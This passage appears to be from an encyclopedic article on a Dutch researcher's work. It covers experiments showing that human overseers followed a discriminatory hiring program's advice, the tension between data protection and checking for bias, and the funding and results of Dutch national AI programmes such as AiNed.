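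Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose one applicant for a job or loan from each of twelve pairs. Some had advice from one of the programs and others had none. The researchers warned those with the discriminatory program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory program's advice as the fair program's, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

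This is a serious problem for the 2022 paper, because the participants had much of what it recommends. They had the authority to ignore the advice, an explanation of it and a warning about its moral implications. But those in the hiring part also had a financial reason to follow it. They earned more if the person they picked got more sums right, and the discriminatory program was more accurate than the other one (91% against 85%). Real companies may create the same incentive. In the follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

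Other studies have found similar results. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people who picked three of five candidates to interview tended to reproduce the bias in the AI's suggestions. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, written by researchers about their own experiment, reports that people did not learn to disregard bad advice, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. The article also gives cases where oversight worked, such as British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistakes.

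The best evidence on the other side comes from *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a study of 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters there can look at a list of candidates recommended by AI before they search the database themselves, or they can skip the list. The study measured fairness by comparing how often equally qualified men and women were selected. The AI's own lists were the least fair. Recruiters working alone did better, and those who looked at the AI's list first and then searched for themselves did best.

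Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the list, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Kaya also works for Jobindex. But the study covers more than two years of real decisions, which would be hard to match in a laboratory experiment.

Two features of the Danish system may explain the better result. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, whereas the professionals in the Commission's experiment could see gender and nationality. Jobindex's recruiters also look for further candidates themselves, rather than only choosing between two people whom a program has already graded. Both features are design decisions, and simply putting a person at the end of the process seems to achieve little, which fits Lagendijk's argument that human control has to be engineered.

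*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, similarly calls for a shift from individual oversight to a system that combines fair software, training and clear rules on when to overrule the AI. The recommendation matters for European law because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

This reply risks making the theory impossible to disprove. If every overseer who fails is found not to have had *meaningful* control, no experiment can count against it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add to the problem by not saying how much control is enough. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine propose testing whether people actually catch the errors, which would help avoid this problem. Such tests would also fit AiTech's original requirement that projects define control in a measurable way.

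### Privacy, prejudice and room for mistakes

Lagendijk discussed data protection in Delta's *What Artificial Intelligence (AI) means to your privacy*, a 2019 article prompted by reports that Google Home devices were listening in on conversations. He said that people should ask who owns the data and what AI can do for them in their own situation, and that developers should attach rules to the data so that nobody can use the data for other purposes. But he warned against making AI "dumb" or hampering research by "overprotecting access to data". He argued that AI progresses through trial and error, and that "researchers and professionals need space to make mistakes".

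In the same article, its author, Davide Zanon, writes that AI "is, and will always be, biased". Lagendijk's own comments on bias are more hopeful. In TU Delft's *Smart systems provide support and also protect against prejudices*, he said that "preferences and prejudices are part of society" and that Delft wanted to develop systems that protect people against them. The phrase "human control by design" in that interview is the university's description of its approach.

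Human control can conflict with protecting people from prejudice, because the more freedom overseers have, the more room they have to act on their own prejudices. In the Commission's experiment, professionals were free to overrule the program. The fair program reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. German professionals preferred German applicants, and Italian professionals preferred Italian ones.

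The 2022 paper offers part of an answer, since the moral limits apply to the people in the system as well as to the AI. It mentions aircraft that block any pilot command that would take the plane outside its safe limits. A hiring system could similarly require a manager to give a reason before overruling it. But the paper also calls for people, not the AI, to decide when to depart from the limits, so the conflict remains.

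Lagendijk's two demands on data also conflict, because strict data protection can make discrimination harder to detect. If a company may use a video interview only for the vacancy it was recorded for, researchers cannot use it to test whether another program would be fairer. Checking for discrimination also requires sensitive data. Kaya and Bogers had to infer the gender of 36% of the people in the Jobindex database, and for another 23% it remained unknown. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author of the Washington study, told HCAMag that getting real hiring data is "almost impossible" because of privacy concerns.

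One reply is that rules about purpose restrict what people do with data and need not bar all access to it. Jobindex hides gender from its recruiters but let researchers use it to check the results. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also allows researchers to reuse personal data for scientific research under certain safeguards. Calculating on encrypted data, as in Lagendijk's earlier work, could sometimes let researchers measure bias without seeing anyone's file.

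One of AiTech's objectives was to "build, test, break, and learn from" systems in practice. Allowing mistakes is harder to defend outside the laboratory, because a failure in a real selection round may lose an applicant a job rather than just delay the researchers. Lagendijk did not tell Delta which failures he would accept.

Zanon also writes in the article that it is wrong to think of AI as an "omniscient and infallible super intelligence", but this is again the journalist's own sentence and not evidence of what Lagendijk thinks. Lagendijk has made no known public statement on extreme or existential risks from AI, and his silence is not evidence of a view either way.

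## The case for national investment in AI and data research

Lagendijk helped plan national programmes that were much larger than AiTech, including AiNed, which received €189 million from the government. He and many colleagues argued that the Netherlands had to spend on this scale because a country can steer AI only if its own researchers know how to build it.

### How the Netherlands steers research money

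NWO, the Dutch Research Council, awards competitive research grants. In the "top sectors", the government, companies and research institutions agree on a research agenda and share the costs. The National Growth Fund, which the government set up in 2020, pays for large projects that should raise the country's long-term income.

Lagendijk was captain of science of the ICT top team from May 2015, when ICT became a top sector, until December 2024. The new sector got its own budget and TKI, a consortium that organises joint research. Lagendijk told IPN that computer science had long felt like "the neglected child" beside physics and chemistry, and that having its own sector gave the field's self-confidence "a major boost". As proof that the field now counts, he cited the National Technology Strategy, in which two of the ten key technologies are clearly computer science.

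That suggests the subject is taken seriously in The Hague, but the rise of AI might have brought this about anyway. Lagendijk was also judging a scheme he had helped lead for almost ten years. He gave others credit too, especially Maarten van Steen, who brought the whole field together as chair of IPN.

### From communication networks to responsible data

Lagendijk began working on national programmes well before AI became a priority. He chaired the Freeband board until 2009, and from 2014 to 2016 he founded and coordinated Commit2Data, a top-sector programme on big data. TU Delft lists the dates of these posts but no results from either programme.

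VWData, which ran from 2018 to 2021, had a different origin. It was part of the Dutch National Research Agenda, which a steering committee had drawn up after consulting the public and presented in November 2015, according to *From Vision for Science to Dutch National Research Agenda in 365 days*. Lagendijk was the figurehead of the agenda's big-data theme and VWData's scientific leader. The project's full name means "responsible value creation using big data", and it promoted two sets of principles. The FAIR principles concern the data themselves:

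- **Findable:** a dataset has a permanent identifier and a description that people and search engines can use.
- **Accessible:** it is clear how to get the data and on what conditions. A hospital can still require permission, so accessible data need not be public.
- **Interoperable:** the data use shared formats and terms, so a researcher can combine blood pressure readings from two hospitals without guessing the units.
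- **Reusable:** the data come with a licence and a record of how someone collected them.

The FACT principles concern what people do with the data:

- **Fairness:** an analysis should not disadvantage people because of prejudice in the data or the method.
- **Accuracy:** analysts should say how certain their conclusions are. If they test 1,000 genes that have nothing to do with a disease, and accept a 5% chance of error each time, about 50 will seem to be linked to it.
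- **Confidentiality:** analysts should answer the question without revealing personal information, for example by calculating on encrypted data.
- **Transparency:** other people should be able to see how the analysts reached their answer.

A project needs both sets, because a bank could keep fully FAIR records of its past loans and still use them to train a program that discriminates.

### "Five past twelve"

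In September 2018 IPN's AI researchers published the *Dutch Artificial Intelligence Manifesto* (2018), which called for a national agenda and for spending on talent to avoid a brain drain. A first version of a national strategy followed a month later, according to the government gazette, Staatscourant (2019). It was the work of AINED, a group that included the ICT top team, NWO, the research organisation TNO and the employers' federation VNO-NCW. Lagendijk took part in AINED and then joined the task force that prepared the Dutch AI Coalition, an alliance of companies, research institutions and public bodies. By 2022 the Coalition represented more than 400 parties.

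In 2019 Lagendijk also chaired the NWO committee that wrote AIREA-NL, the country's first national AI research agenda. Twenty-nine experts suggested its scope and main questions. Twelve editors, including Lagendijk, then wrote a draft and revised it after a public consultation. On 14 November Lagendijk, Natali Helberger and Maarten de Rijke presented the agenda to NWO's president, as TU Delft's *First national research agenda for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records.

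*Artificial Intelligence Research Agenda for the Netherlands* (van den Bosch, van Dijck and ten other editors, 2019) recommended well-funded research on four subjects: the components of AI, complete AI systems, how AI systems work with people, and how they affect society. Research on all four should also consider matters such as accountability, explainability and the use of data and energy. The editors believed that AI should work with people and not simply replace them. They wanted universities to train more specialists, offer young researchers competitive starting packages and publish their results openly.

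They gave five reasons for urgency. Successful AI attracts users, whose data improve it, so the winner may take the whole market. Countries are competing for power and for talent. Governments must reduce the risks of AI if they want the public to accept it, and many employees will need new skills.

Lagendijk put it more bluntly in *‘The Netherlands is losing ground in artificial intelligence’*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's newspaper, Cursor: "It isn't five to twelve, it is five past twelve." He said Dutch research was still very good, but other countries were speeding up, and Germany and Sweden offered researchers much better terms. He wanted European values to govern how AI affects people's lives, and did not want the United States or China to "call the shots". He told the journalist Erik te Roller that the Netherlands had to find more money immediately to lead developments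 in AI.

Dutch funding for AI was already growing fast. The share of NWO's project money that went to AI rose from 1.5% in 2016 to 12.3% in 2019, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *Research on artificial intelligence in the Netherlands*. This does not refute Lagendijk, who was comparing the Netherlands with its competitors.

### What the government granted and spent

The large investment came through the Growth Fund. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and the AI Coalition applied for funding for AiNed, a programme named after the 2018 initiative, and an independent committee advised the cabinet on the application. *Brief van de ministers van Economische Zaken en Klimaat en Financiën* (2021) explains that the cabinet set aside up to €276 million in April 2021. Only €44 million of this was a firm grant. Another €44 million was conditional on progress, and the fund reserved the remaining €188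 million until the applicants had produced a better plan.

| Decision (€ million) | Granted so far | Conditional | Reserved | Dropped so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | 44 | 44 | 188 | 0 |
| April 2022 | 160.5 | 44 | 0 | 71.5 |
| July 2024 | 189 | 0 | 0 | 87 |

AiNed thus received about two thirds of the original maximum. In *AiNed* (2022), the fund's advisory committee called the programme fragmented. The committee had asked for one or two areas of application, but the applicants kept four, along with six research topics and seven regional centres. The committee agreed to pay for one large project, instead of the six requested, to test a new way of introducing AI. It also rejected a one-day course for 35,000 people because a free national course already existed, and cut the budget for networks and overheads from €57.7 million to €20 million.

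Two years later the applicants asked for €15 million for three more large projects. The committee's *Advies voorwaardelijke toekenningen en reserveringen* (2024) recommended refusing, because the application did not explain what the projects were for or how AiNed would select them. The cabinet agreed, as the Ministry of Economic Affairs reported in its *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2024), and €15.5 million went back to the fund.

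The ministry has to commit a programme's grant to particular projects before paying it out in stages. By the end of 2025 it had committed €92.3 million of AiNed's grant and paid out €51.1 million, or 27% of the full grant, according to the ministry's *Jaarverslag van het Nationaal Groeifonds (L)* (2026). Across all Growth Fund projects run by ministries, 36% had been paid out, although many of them started later.

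Lagendijk said in 2019 that funding was needed at once, but approval can be slow. On 24 January 2025, the government agency RVO received TNO's application for funding for a laboratory on language models in logistics. RVO's grant letter, *Besluit tot verlening subsidie* (2026), is dated 13 August 2026, almost nineteen months later.

Lagendijk joined AiNed's board in 2022, after the first award. In 2023 he also became chair of the advisory committee for ROBUST, an NWO programme on trustworthy AI. The AI Coalition and AiNed merged to form AIC4NL in January 2025. AiNed continues until 2030 as a programme coordinated by AIC4NL.

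### Can a small country compete by spending?

AiNed's grant is about €19 million a year over ten years. Te Roller pointed out that Britain, France and Germany were already investing billions in AI in 2019. If AI is a winner-take-all technology, as van den Bosch and colleagues argued, this gap is a reason to doubt that a modest Dutch programme can catch up.

Their argument is stronger if the aim is to have enough experts to judge, adapt and regulate AI that other countries build. Van den Bosch and colleagues went further, writing that a country can steer AI towards the good of society only if it helps to develop the technology. That seems too strong, since governments routinely regulate medicines from abroad. But they need people who understand the evidence, and a country that loses its AI researchers will struggle to train them.

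Carlo van de Weijer, who directed Eindhoven's AI institute, partly disagreed with Lagendijk in Cursor. He also wanted substantial investment, but thought the Netherlands should excel in its own specialities, such as combining AI with machines. NWO had warned that the country had dropped from fifth to fourteenth in a year in an index of how ready governments were to use AI. Van de Weijer was unimpressed, saying there were as many lists as regions. A country's abilities rarely change that much in a year, so the drop was weak evidence of decline. Yet one of AiNed's long-term aims is to keep or improve the Dutch position in such an index. The advisory committee's *Jaarverslag 2025* notes that the rankings do not directly match the programme's targets.

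ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, made a similar point about specialising when NWO consulted it on the draft agenda. Its response, Muller's *Recommendations for the Artificial Intelligence Research Agenda for the Netherlands* (2019), advised NWO to concentrate on sectors where the country was already strong and to avoid talk of an AI race. The final agenda still described a "geopolitical race" and a raging battle for talent.

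The Growth Fund did invest heavily in one field, quantum technology, which received €614.9 million, more than three times as much as AiNed. The committee's reason in 2021 was that Dutch quantum science was already strong. AiNed's applicants countered that AI is useful in almost every sector, so spreading it requires centres all over the country. The committee accepted this argument for the regional centres but still worried about fragmentation.

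Project funding also does not solve the whole talent problem. Van de Weijer said national salary norms made it harder for Dutch universities to compete for researchers, and suggested joint contracts with companies. AiNed now has €9 million for fellowships meant to keep senior researchers in the country, which addresses Lagendijk's worry more directly than most of the programme does.

The broader complaint that the Netherlands invests too little has better support. Public and private spending on research and development was 2.3% of GDP, against a target of 3% for 2030, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). The Growth Fund will not close this gap. It was meant to have €20 billion, but the Schoof government cut €6.8 billion and cancelled the last two rounds of applications. The advisory committee warned in 2022 that AI needs permanent government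 effort and that a temporary fund is the wrong instrument for it.

### Whose aims do the programmes serve?

Companies helped to shape Dutch AI policy from the start. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and the employers' federation jointly commissioned the task force that set up the Coalition, and the consultancy Boston Consulting had worked on the 2018 strategy. Academics wrote AIREA-NL, but they had interests too, since they were asking the government to pay for more research. Lagendijk chaired the AIREA-NL committee and later joined the board of a programme that funds such research. In a small country the same experts are bound to hold several of these roles, which makes outside scrutiny important. The Growth Fund's committee provided some when it turned down almost a third of AiNed's possible budget.

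The fund's purpose also favours economic aims. In 2024 the committee rejected a €112.6 million plan to improve how people settle legal disputes. It agreed that reducing conflict was important for society, but the plan's contribution to national income was unclear and nobody had offered to share the costs. The plan had other serious faults and might have been rejected anyway, but these criteria are harder to meet for a project whose main benefit is fairer treatment of citizens than for one that helps companies sell a product.

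AiNed addresses public concerns through its ELSA labs, which study the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI. In 2021 the committee chose the labs as one of the four activities to start first, and in 2024 they received another €8 million. By then the plans seemed to concentrate on the law, so the committee asked AiNed not to neglect ethics and social effects.

Companies have so far contributed less than planned. The applicants expected €1.27 from the market for every euro in their 2022 request. According to the advisory committee, all participants, including universities, had promised €76.9 million by the end of 2025 against €93.6 million in committed grants, or about 82 cents per euro. The comparison is rough, because contributions differ between activities and several of the larger activities had barely begun. The participants included 161 small and medium-sized companies and 15 large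 ones.

Nobody can yet say whether the public is getting good value. The Ministry of Economic Affairs considers it too early to draw conclusions about the Growth Fund. It planned a first evaluation of the whole fund for 2026, based on the projects' annual monitoring reports. The committee bases its account of AiNed largely on information that it receives from the ministry and checks. It considers AiNed on schedule for its preparatory milestones and expects concrete market results from 2026.

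AiNed had planned to train 10,000 company employees, but it agreed with the ministry to replace that target with courses tailored to each company. The tailored courses may well be better, but without a target that is easy to check, it will be harder to tell whether the programme has succeeded.
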